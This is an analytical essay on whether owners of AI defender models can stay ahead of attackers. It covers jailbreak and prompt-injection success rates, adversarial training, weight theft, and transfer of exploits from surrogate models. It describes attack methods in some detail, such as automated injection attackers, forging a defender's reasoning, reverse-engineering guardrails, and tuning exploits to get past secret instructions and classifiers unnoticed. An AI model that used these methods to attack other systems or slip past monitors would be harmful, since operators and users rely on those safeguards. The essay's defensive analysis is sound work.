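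### Rehearsing for a single attempt

Most of these experiments let the attacker try repeatedly on the case being scored. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) allowed only one attempt per case. Its defenders were two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running one of three language models. The attackers were AI agents that could not see inside the defenders. They practiced on one set of tasks, up to 100 times for each combination of defender and test, and recorded why they thought each attack had worked. They were then scored on a separate set of tasks, with one attempt at each and no feedback.

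They succeeded in 47.0% of these single attempts, averaged over all the combinations. The best earlier automated method managed 32.8% after more rehearsal. But attacks that the tests' designers had already published averaged about 37% on the same tasks, so the improvement over earlier attacks was only about 10 percentage points. Success rates ranged from about three-quarters on one set of tests to between a fifth and a quarter on another.

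Rehearsal results were a poor guide to the final attempts. When Mao and colleagues removed the component that checked the attackers' explanations for errors, success in rehearsal barely changed, falling from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on the unseen tasks fell by 17.8 percentage points. The defender was the same system in both, and only the tasks differed. An attacker with a perfect copy of a model may therefore still have a carry-over rate well below one, unless they can also reproduce the situation in which the live defender will encounter the attack. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which trains a black-box attacker, treats this as feasible, assuming that an attacker working offline controls the whole test environment and can see whether the user's original task still succeeds.

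### Wrong outputs and changed values

These experiments all count lost games, forbidden answers or harmful actions. None tests whether an attacker can make a lasting change to what a defender values. KataGo's weights did not change when it lost, and a language model that obeys an injected instruction normally starts its next conversation unchanged.

An attacker could still defeat an AI that guards a set of values for centuries by getting it to take a single irreversible action, such as handing over control of its own future training. If operators could notice and undo the action, the attacker would need an exploit that kept working or that altered the defender itself, and these studies give no success rate for such exploits. The Go experiments come closest to sustained manipulation, because the adversary had to steer KataGo through a whole game, but KataGo lost because it misjudged the position,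 and its objective never changed.

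## Does a defender of equal ability gain as much from its own copy?

The defender's owner normally has a copy before any attacker does, and can attack it in private, find which attacks work and retrain the model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes this as common practice against prompt injection, with an automated attacker doing the search. If the owner fixes every weakness that an equally capable attacker would later find, the attacker gains nothing from having a copy.

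But the owner has the harder task. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that in software, a defender has to look for every flaw, while an attacker can use any flaw the defender has not found and fixed. How much this matters depends on the number of flaws, how thoroughly each side searches, and whether they find the same ones.

### Success at equal capability

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how jailbreak success depends on the relative capability of attacker and defender. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They tested more than 600 pairs, with 22 open models as attackers and 29 models as defenders, including commercial ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They retrained the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples so that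 they would not refuse. Each attacker then had up to 25 attempts to get the defender to answer each of 50 harmful requests. The attackers used four published methods that imitate human tactics such as role play, persuasion and a gradual build-up over several messages.

Averaged over all defenders, success rose almost linearly with the attacker's score. Against a given defender, it fell sharply once the defender was the more capable. Panfilov and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the results. If *A* and *D* are the attacker's and defender's scores as fractions, the capability gap is

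δ = ln(*A* / (1 − *A*)) − ln(*D* / (1 − *D*)),

and the predicted success rate *p* satisfies

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *k*δ + *b*.

Here *k* sets how quickly success changes with the gap, and *b* sets the success rate when there is no gap. The median values were *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. Panfilov and colleagues do not give a success rate for equal capability, but setting δ = 0 in their curve gives 1 / (1 + e^0.79), or about 31%. An attacker scoring 70% against a defender scoring 60% would succeed about 49% of the time. If the scores were reversed, the attacker would succeed about 17% of the time.

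A rate of 31% is not very reassuring for the defender, because the attacker gets an answer to about 15 of the 50 requests within 25 attempts each, and an attacker with a copy could make far more attempts. The curve is also only a median, and Panfilov and colleagues left four early Llama models out of it. Those models resisted much stronger attackers than their scores would suggest, probably because of heavy safety training.

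It is not clear how much of the defenders' resistance came from capability itself. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini models became much more capable from early 2024 but did not improve similarly against prompt injection. Models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models were not reliably harder to attack unless they had safety training. Newer models tend to have higher scores and more safety training, so the curve may partly reflect the training.

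A more serious limit is that the attacks were human-like and black-box, and the attacking models had not trained against the defender. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker model trained to attack might not follow the trend. This happened in Go, where an adversary that lost to human amateurs beat KataGo after training against a frozen copy of it.

There is similar evidence for language models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker of the same name, which OpenAI built by further training its model GPT-5.5 to carry out prompt injections. Against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios from a public contest, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. GPT-5.5 without the attack training did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack. It did better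 when it could first try attacks on the defender, but remained well behind GPT-Red. The 31% figure is therefore better read as what general ability alone achieves in a short attack than as a limit on what an equally capable attacker can do with a copy.

### A pool of flaws

A good search by the owner may still not be enough. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the defender has 20 flaws. The owner searches first and repairs every flaw it finds, and then the attacker searches. Each side finds any given flaw with probability 0.9, independently of the other.

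For each flaw, the chance that the owner misses it and the attacker finds it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The chance that this happens for none of the 20 flaws is 0.91^20, or about 15%. The attacker therefore has about an 85% chance of holding at least one working exploit, even though the owner has repaired 18 flaws on average.

| Searches by the two sides | Chance that the attacker holds an unrepaired flaw |
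|---|---|
| Each finds 90% of flaws, independently | 85% |
| The attacker searches twice as much | 88% |
| The owner searches twice as much | 17% |
| Both search twice as much | 18% |
| The two searches always agree on half of the flaws | 61% |
| They always agree on nine-tenths of the flaws | 17% |
| They agree on every flaw | 0% |

*Results of the illustrative model with 20 flaws. Searching twice as much catches 90% of the flaws that the first search missed. To "agree" on a flaw means that both sides find it or both miss it.*

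The attacker already finds most of the exploits the owner left behind, so more effort by the attacker adds little. More effort by the owner makes a large difference, so a head start helps if the owner uses it to search and repair more before the model's weights are fixed.

The owner can also enlist other people to look for errors. *The Mathematics of Obscurity* (Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch, 2010) models this choice for software. Publishing the code makes errors easier to find and attracts more people to look for them, but some of those people want to exploit them.

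*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) analyses a similar model of undiscovered software flaws. If there are *N* flaws and each side expects to find *x* of them, the expected number that only the attacker finds is *x*(*N* − *x*)/*N*. This number rises until each side finds half of the flaws, then falls towards zero as each side finds the rest. With 20 flaws, it peaks at five and drops to 1.8 when each side finds 18. More searching by both sides therefore helps attackers at first, when the two sides tend to find different flaws, and defenders later, when they have few flaws left to find.

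An AI's owner may never reach the later stage. An attacker with a copy of a defender that doesn't change can keep searching for years, so a cautious owner would assume that the attacker eventually finds every unrepaired flaw. If the owner has a 99% chance of repairing each flaw, the chance that such an attacker finds at least one unrepaired flaw is 18% with 20 flaws and more than 99.9% with 1,000. To keep that chance below 5% with 1,000 flaws, the owner's chance of missing each flaw could be no more than about one in 20,000.

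Nobody knows how many flaws a language model has, or even how to count them. The number of texts that would make it misbehave is probably enormous, but many may work for the same reason. If one round of training removes a whole family of attacks, the owner only has to find every family, and there might be few enough to do that. If training removes only the attacks in the training data and close variants, the owner has little hope of removing them all. Repairs can also introduce new flaws, which the model above leaves out.

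### Would the same model find the same flaws?

The 85% figure depends on the two searches being independent. If the attacker runs exactly the same search as the owner, it will find only flaws the owner has already repaired.

Figures from ordinary software suggest that people often find different flaws. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reported that the flaws found by attackers and defenders overlapped by 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature products. Those figures are old and come from a time when skilled bug hunters relied little on automated tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the flaws found by highly optimised tools might overlap more than those found by people, which their analysis shows would favour the defender.

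Two copies of the same AI probably overlap much more in the attacks they find than two human teams do, because the copies have the same knowledge and habits. In preliminary experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, and it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Another attacker trained the same way might settle on the same class. Even unrelated searches sometimes find the same attack. Outside researchers independently discovered one of GPT-Red's most effective attacks, which imitates the defender's reasoning so that the defender mistakes it for its own thoughts.

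However, the attacker has no reason to copy the owner's search and can give the same model different instructions and tools, train it differently, or read about the owner's methods and look elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues increased variety by training one attacker against nine fixed defenders. Attacks it found against one defender often failed against others, which suggests it had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

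The attacker also benefits from searching after the owner. It searches a copy of the repaired model, so any exploit it finds still works. Two copies of one model are likely to find many of the same flaws at first. But if repeating the owner's search finds nothing, a patient attacker can reduce the overlap by changing methods, and can continue with no operator watching. The owner can vary its search too, but it has to guess which methods an attacker will try.

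### What extra computing buys

Howe and colleagues most directly compare the compute needed for attack and defence. They made text classifiers, including spam filters, from language models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights. They attacked these classifiers by adding a short string to the end of each message, then used adversarial training to make them more resistant. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 attacks to a pool, whether or not they had succeeded, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary messages. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5%.

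They then calculated how much computing per message an attacker would need to reach a 2% success rate against the spam filters. At every model size, when the owner doubled the computing used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the 2% rate with less than double the computing. This difference compounds over repeated doublings. If each doubling by the owner hypothetically forced the attacker to use 1.5 times as much computing, ten doublings would multiply the owner's training computing by 1,024 and the attacker's computing by only about 58.

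The balance shifted towards defence as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. They extrapolate from classifiers that are small by 2026 standards, and Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the benefits of size vary between types of attack. The compute used for attack and for defence is also not quite comparable, because the owner's training protects every message while the attacker uses compute for each one, and an attacker who needs only one success has to do this only once.

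Adversarial training also protected poorly against unfamiliar attacks. Howe and colleagues trained models on attack strings placed at the end of a message, then tested them with the string in other positions. Larger models kept most of their resistance when the string came nine-tenths of the way through the message, but no model reliably resisted strings at the start.

An owner can also let the defender use more computation while it runs. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps a model resist attacks. The tests used two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, with no special training against the attacks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage in which the attacker could write anything, for example to try to make the model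 answer 42. For any fixed amount of effort by the attacker, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

Longer reasoning did not help much when the rules were ambiguous. Given a harmful request, an automated attacker could usually reword it so that the model could answer without clearly breaking its rules. Zaremba and colleagues also asked 40 human testers to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest.

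Doubling the number of attempts an attacker needs matters much more on a live system than on a copy. If operators catch half of all failed attempts, the formula given earlier implies that the attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught falls from about 17% to 8%. On a copy, the attacker just makes another dozen attempts, though each takes somewhat more compute because the copy also reasons for longer. The owner pays for the extra reasoning on every input the live defender receives.

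*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning adds the most resistance to models that are already robust, so it may work better alongside adversarial training than instead of it. But Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning makes a model less robust when the intermediate steps are accessible. An owner can hide the live defender's reasoning, but an attacker with the weights can read all of the copy's reasoning.

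### Developers' attacks on their own models

Google's work on Gemini shows that an owner's first results can be misleading. Shi and colleagues tested prompt injections in emails and calendar events, designed to make Gemini send the attacker private information such as a passport number. The attacker does not know what the user has already said to Gemini, so the same text has to work across many conversations. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no added defences, at least one automated method succeeded more than 70% of the time in every scenario, and a highly effective attack cost less than $10 to produce.

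Google then used these methods to generate thousands of successful attacks, paired each one with a safe response, and added the pairs to Gemini 2.5's training data. Shi and colleagues tested the new model on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against the old one, and the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But when they searched for new attacks using Gemini 2.5 itself, the best method succeeded 53.6% of the time in the email scenario, compared with 99.8% for Gemini 2.0, and 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario, compared with 100%.

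The conditions favoured the owner, because the attacks in the new tests came from the same search methods as the training data. The email function was also in the training data. The calendar function was not, which may explain why the model did worse there. Training almost eliminated attacks from the method that builds strings of unlikely text, but it worked less well against the method that rewrites attacks in ordinary language. The best attacks in both scenarios took 2,160 queries to find, a small number for someone with a private copy.

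As a second layer of defence, Shi and colleagues added a warning after the untrusted text, telling Gemini not to reveal private information. The 94.6% rate fell to 6.2%. They caution that the warning may not work against attacks more complex than these, which require only one extra action. It could also stop Gemini from sharing information when the user wants it to.

OpenAI has since done this kind of self-testing on a much larger scale. *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* describes how OpenAI first trained an automated attacker against the agent in its web browser. OpenAI said then that it expected to work on the problem for years. GPT-Red followed in 2026. Wallace and colleagues trained it alongside a group of defenders, rewarding the attacker for successful injections and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, the attacker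 had to find new methods. The training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models.

GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier GPT-5 model, including GPT-5.5, the model from which it was made. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a separate exercise that allowed GPT-Red to query the defender, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. All the human attacks from the earlier contest failed against GPT-5.6. Across tests using other attacks and scenarios left out of training, GPT-5.6's resistance rate ranged from just over half to 89%.

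This is the best published evidence that an owner can get ahead of a strong attacker, but the attacker was not at full strength because GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, but not GPT-5.6. Someone with a copy of GPT-5.6 could continue GPT-Red's training against it, much as KataGo's adversary began to win again after more training against the repaired program. Wallace and colleagues found that training only the attacker made it better against the defender it had trained against and worse against others. An attacker with one target would not be hindered by this narrowness, although it is a drawback for a developer who wants broad protection.

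### Can the owner stay ahead?

The optimistic case is that owners have advantages over most attackers. They get the model first, can afford very large training runs, and can keep their best attacking models to themselves. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to help train a better attacker, which would in turn help make the next model more robust. For ordinary software, the LessWrong post *Vulnerabilities and exploits* argues that AI will eventually favour defence because owners will be able to search thoroughly what people could only sample. It also predicts a difficult transition in 2026 and 2027 because repairs reach users slowly.

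Flaws in a language model are harder to fix reliably than flaws in ordinary software. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can often correct it and check that the fault has gone. Retraining a language model changes its behaviour in ways nobody can fully check. Gemini 2.5, for example, resisted thousands of known attacks but almost always failed against a new one. Shi and colleagues conclude that listing all possible attacks is intractable, and recommend adding safeguards around the model as well as training it.

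Outside researchers have also continued to break the newest systems. *Climbing the Hill*, published two months after GPT-Red, trained an attacker on a series of increasingly robust models, starting with ones it could beat. The attacker, built without the resources of a leading AI company, succeeded against frontier models and leading defences, and also worked on models and tests it had never trained on.

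For most commercial uses, cutting the attack success rate from 90% to 4% is a large improvement, because a successful attack takes more attempts and live monitoring has more failed ones to catch. Against an attacker with an exact copy, the same improvement may only lengthen the search. At 4% per independent trial, the attacker would need 25 private trials on average to find an exploit. The owner could cancel the attacker's advantage only by making exploits so rare that even a long search, trained on the finished defender, found none. No developer has shown this for a general-purpose language model.

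## Can the weights be kept secret?

Keeping the weights secret is the most direct remedy, because an attacker without a copy has nothing to search. But secrecy is hard to maintain, because the owner has to prevent even a single theft for as long as the defending AI is in use.

### How a copy gets out

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real systems. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting faulty software, stealing a password or finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine. Others include tampering with equipment before a supplier delivers it and breaking into a data centre.

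Insiders may not need to break in. An employee may take a bribe, give in to extortion or have joined the company to steal from it. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

Some owners deliberately release the weights, as "open-weight" models that anyone can download. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor have used Chinese open-weight models for work including customer assistance and coding. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another congressional committee, found that such models are already common across the American economy and that much of their use is hard to track. An attacker who learns which model a company uses can download it too. If the company has customised its version, the public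 one is a surrogate, though possibly a very close one. Release also cannot be undone, and RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies of a model that is already public.

Other defenders have to run on equipment that the owner doesn't control, such as a camera at a door, a vehicle or a customer's own server. An attacker who captures or buys the device has the weights, as Goodfellow's intruder did. Encryption and tamper-resistant hardware can make the weights hard to read, but the attacker can still switch the device on and try inputs, which is gray-box access.

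Attackers can sometimes use a model without permission even if they don't have its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to reach Anthropic models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic closed the route on the day it learned of the problem in April 2026. But it learned from an outside tip, so its own monitoring had apparently missed the intrusion. An attacker can also train an imitation on a model's answers, which doesn't require leaked weights.

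### RAND's five security levels

RAND divides attackers into five categories by skill and resources, and defines a security level for each.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack indiscriminately | Standard commercial security products and access controls |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
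| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of the weights while in use, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

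*RAND's security levels, condensed. Each level includes the measures of those below it.*

Attackers differ widely in ability. In one example from RAND's announcement of the report, an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing weakness in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state has more than an 80% chance. These estimates assume the company has only basic security, and they cover one step of a theft that might need several.

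RAND judged in 2024 that level five was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Level five's requirement for isolated storage also has an exception for weights in production use. A defending AI that answers requests all day must run on machines with some connection to its users, so isolated storage can protect only the spare copies of its weights.

The experts agreed on most measures for the lower levels but not for the higher ones. Some thought level three would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, a limit that others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

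### Current protection

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three. The rating implies that both companies can withstand conventional attacks but remain exposed to espionage by capable states. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not independently verify the report. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither fully meets level three (quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026).

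Anthropic had conceded much of this in August, in its *Risk Report* (2026). According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designed its protections to stop criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no leading developer meets that higher standard. It also expects protection to become harder, partly because new data centres vary in their security, and partly because closing the legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities makes theft more attractive.

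In May 2025, Anthropic said its controls include a rule that two people must approve access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The limit works because the files are large. RAND puts the weights of leading models in the terabytes. At one gigabit per second, a thief could send out two terabytes in about four and a half hours, but at ten megabits per second the transfer would take more than 18 days, which gives the operators much longer to notice. The limit does not stop someone who carries the weights out on a disk. Some of RAND's experts called this measure extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

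Anthropic told the Financial Times that countering state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security problem for government and industry to address together. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* reports that, according to Anthropic's spokesperson, the company had recently postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of staff to security work and restricted the use of its development computers. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

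Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, gives more detail from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay. He also wrote that the company had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Few of those issues can have led directly to the weights, but the number suggests that a determined intruder might have had many weaknesses to exploit.

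Few cases of stolen weights are known, Reuters journalist Alexandra Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. In autumn 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask about every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to reach their weights, and how they guard against such attempts. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes the theft of intellectual property in an attack on a large American company's AI data centre, but does not specify what was taken.

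The short list is only mildly reassuring. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state operations they knew about had never become public, and skilled intruders often stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. An owner who doesn't know about a theft has no reason to replace the defender, so the thief can keep searching for as long as needed.

### Weights as a secret key

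Military cryptographers faced a similar problem in the nineteenth century. In *La Cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy captures it, and that its users should be able to change the key at will. Too many people handle the machinery for it to stay secret. Engineers still follow *Kerckhoffs's principle*, which requires a system to remain secure when an attacker knows everything about it except a small key.

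Model weights are harder to keep secret than a cryptographic key. A typical modern key is 256 bits long, or 32 bytes, and two terabytes of weights are more than 60 billion times larger. A key can also stay inside a dedicated chip that calculates with it and never outputs it, whereas the weights have to be in the memory of every machine that runs the model, and a widely used model may run on thousands. RAND recommends developing a similar sealed device for AI, but said in 2024 that this needed more research.

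A stolen key is also far easier to replace than stolen weights. A computer can generate a new key almost instantly, and the stolen one is then useless for anything protected by the new one. To replace a model's weights completely, the owner has to train it again. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. The owner can instead change the existing weights with a little more training, but many old exploits may still work.

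Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. They accept a secret in a defence if the owner can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Weights are not easy to replace, and an attacker may be able to extract them to some extent through queries, since every answer a model gives depends on them.

Even if the weights were perfectly guarded, secrecy would only hide the defender's exploits, not remove them, because the weights determine what the defender does, including what it does wrong. A key, by contrast, is a random number with no flaws of its own, and it protects a message because there are too many possible keys for an attacker to guess the right one. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the weights are part of the machinery, and an owner who follows it would design the defender on the assumption that an attacker will eventually have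 the weights.

### Secrecy or outside scrutiny

Guarding the weights is worth the money even if the defender also plans for a leak. In the earlier illustration, a perfect copy raised the attacker's chance of success from about 1% to near certainty. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of stealing the weights, and attacks the live defender anyway if the theft fails. The overall chance of success is then about 11%, nearly all of it from the theft. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 1%, the overall chance falls to about 2%.

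Keeping the weights secret also gives the operators a chance to detect an attack, because a thief usually has to enter a network or building that they monitor. RAND's level three includes decoys that legitimate staff have no reason to touch, so touching one exposes an intruder. If a theft takes months to prepare, the owner also has those months to look for flaws and fix them.

The argument for openness is that other people will find flaws the owner has missed. Outside researchers add to the owner's search, which made a large difference in the illustration with 20 flaws. They are also likely to use methods the owner didn't think of.

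Cryptographers work this way. A recent example is HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so a key cut from 128 bits to 64 would take about 18 billion billion times less work to break. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (September 2026), the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so the flaw put no users at risk.

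Publication made that possible because outsiders could attack the design while it was still easy to withdraw. But the case also shows that a clean record may be weak evidence of security. Two years of expert review had missed a flaw that one researcher and an AI found in less than three days of computing. If HAWK had gone into use first, an attacker with the same model could have found the flaw in private.

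The comparison with AI weights is weak in two respects. HAWK's designers published the method but left each user to generate a secret key, so readers of the design could not forge anyone's signature. Publishing a defender's weights leaves no such secret. The designers could also abandon HAWK after one serious flaw, whereas the owner of a language model can expect people to keep finding flaws, and training against each one may leave related flaws in place. An open review would have to eliminate almost all the remaining exploits to outweigh the harm of giving every attacker a copy.

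Owners can get some of the benefit without publishing the weights, by giving outsiders supervised access as Casper and colleagues describe. Amodei has called for independent evaluators with access to companies' internal operations, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has supported giving evaluators access to internal systems. A few dozen invited experts will try fewer things than the whole world would, and each is another potential insider threat. Still, this seems better than full release for a defender whose weights will stay fixed for a long time, provided the reviewers have enough time and computing power and the owner acts on what they find.

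### What a weight file leaves out

A thief who has the weights still lacks other parts of the defender. The live model usually receives instructions from its operator before it sees any input. It may keep a memory of earlier events and use tools, such as a database of permitted visitors. Separate programs may check its inputs and outputs. Each difference between the thief's set-up and the live one can make an exploit fail.

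An AI system can have safeguards outside its weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has more *classifiers*, separate models that block dangerous requests. Someone who stole the weights would have the core of both systems. An exploit developed on the weights alone might work on Mythos 5 but trigger a classifier on Fable 5.

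One of RAND's suggested level-two measures uses this gap deliberately by adding a secret piece of text before each user's input. The text is small and quick to change, so it resembles a cryptographic key much more than the weights do. But an exploit developed with the wrong text may still work, whereas a guessed key fails if even one bit is wrong. An attacker might also get the live model to output some of the secret text, since the model reads it with every input.

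An attacker can prepare for unknown instructions by writing many plausible versions and keeping only exploits that work with nearly all of them. Suppose an exploit succeeds with 100 fresh versions in a row. If it failed with more than 3% of such versions, the chance of such a run would be less than 5%. The attacker can then be fairly confident of success, as long as the real instructions resemble the guesses. Secret instructions of a familiar type therefore make the attacker do some extra computing and may barely lower the carry-over rate, though unusual ones could lower it much more.

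Published experiments give only indirect evidence on the size of the effect. Nasr and colleagues' automated attack usually beat the MELON defence even when the attacker didn't know it was there, so hiding a defence may not help much. But a short warning that Shi and colleagues added to Gemini's input stopped most attacks in their calendar test. So text outside the weights can matter a great deal, although an attacker who guessed the warning was there could practise attacks against it.

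A defender's memory is harder to guess than its instructions. A defender that has dealt with the same people for years may draw on many earlier conversations when it responds to a request, and an outsider would struggle to reconstruct them. This helps most against exploits that depend on what the defender remembers. An exploit that works regardless of the conversation would still carry over from the attacker's copy.

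A secret classifier can force attackers to do part of their search on the live system, where operators can look for the many blocked queries that an attack like Davies and colleagues' produces. Suppose an exploit found on the stolen weights has an 80% chance of working under the live instructions, and an independent classifier misses a quarter of such exploits, so the carry-over rate is 20%. If operators catch half of all failed attempts, the attacker has a one in three chance of succeeding before being caught, instead of near certainty.

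These secrets can leak as well, and an insider who can reach the weights may be able to reach the instructions and classifiers too. In spring 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #162* reported a full leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Such code can show an attacker how the agent assembles its instructions and calls its tools. If the owner keeps the classifiers on separate machines, under different staff, a thief has to steal them separately. If the owner learns of a leak, rewriting instructions or retraining a small classifier takes far less time and money than training a new defender.

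## Can an attacker rehearse without the real weights?

An attacker who cannot get the defender's weights can search for exploits on a surrogate model, because an exploit that works on one model often works on another trained for the same task. Researchers call this *transfer*.

In a 2019 project called Proof Pudding, Will Pearce and Nick Landers built an imitation of a commercial email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. The filter wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed, where a recipient could read them. Pearce and Landers sent many messages through the filter, collected the scores and trained their own model to predict them. They studied this model offline to learn which words changed the score, then wrote messages that the real filter rated more favourably. The messages they sent to collect scores did not have to be malicious, so the filter's operators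 had little reason to notice them.

Attackers can use the same approach on the filters around language models. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes imitations of the filters used with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The imitations predicted the original filters' decisions well, even on a type of attack missing from the imitations' training data. Keeping a classifier secret is therefore harder than it looks, although an attacker has to query the live classifier to imitate it.

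### Why exploits carry over

The simplest explanation is shared data. Two models that learn from similar examples end up giving similar outputs, including similar wrong ones. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, work out what this implies in a simple case. Suppose a model calculates

*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*),

where φ(*x*) is a list of *H* numbers that represents the input *x* inside the model, and *w* is the list of weights that turns it into an output. A second model could represent the same input as *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and use the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is any invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so both models give the same output for every input. Anyone who fools the first model by changing *x* also fools the second.

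An attacker can hope to carry over a text or a picture from a surrogate to the real model, but not a direct change to the surrogate's internal numbers. Adding δ to the representation shifts the first model's output by *w* · δ and the second's by *w* · (*Q*δ). If *Q* is a random rotation, the best attack on the first model has on average about √(2/(π*H*)) times as much effect on the second. With *H* = 4,096, that is just over 1%, and the effect is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one.

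Gupta and colleagues found this pattern in real networks when they trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Images altered to fool one classifier fooled the others about as often, or slightly less often, while changes to its internal layers mostly failed to carry over. These results show that identical training data is enough for transfer. They don't show how much two companies' data must overlap, and companies rarely disclose what data they use.

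A second explanation is that models learn similar features. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. To measure how alike two models were, it listed, for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then checked how much the two models' lists overlapped. It also tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. The more alike two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, but transfer was never weak between very similar models.

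This fits the algebra above, because rotation doesn't change the overlap measure. Two models can group the same prompts together even if their internal numbers are otherwise unrelated.

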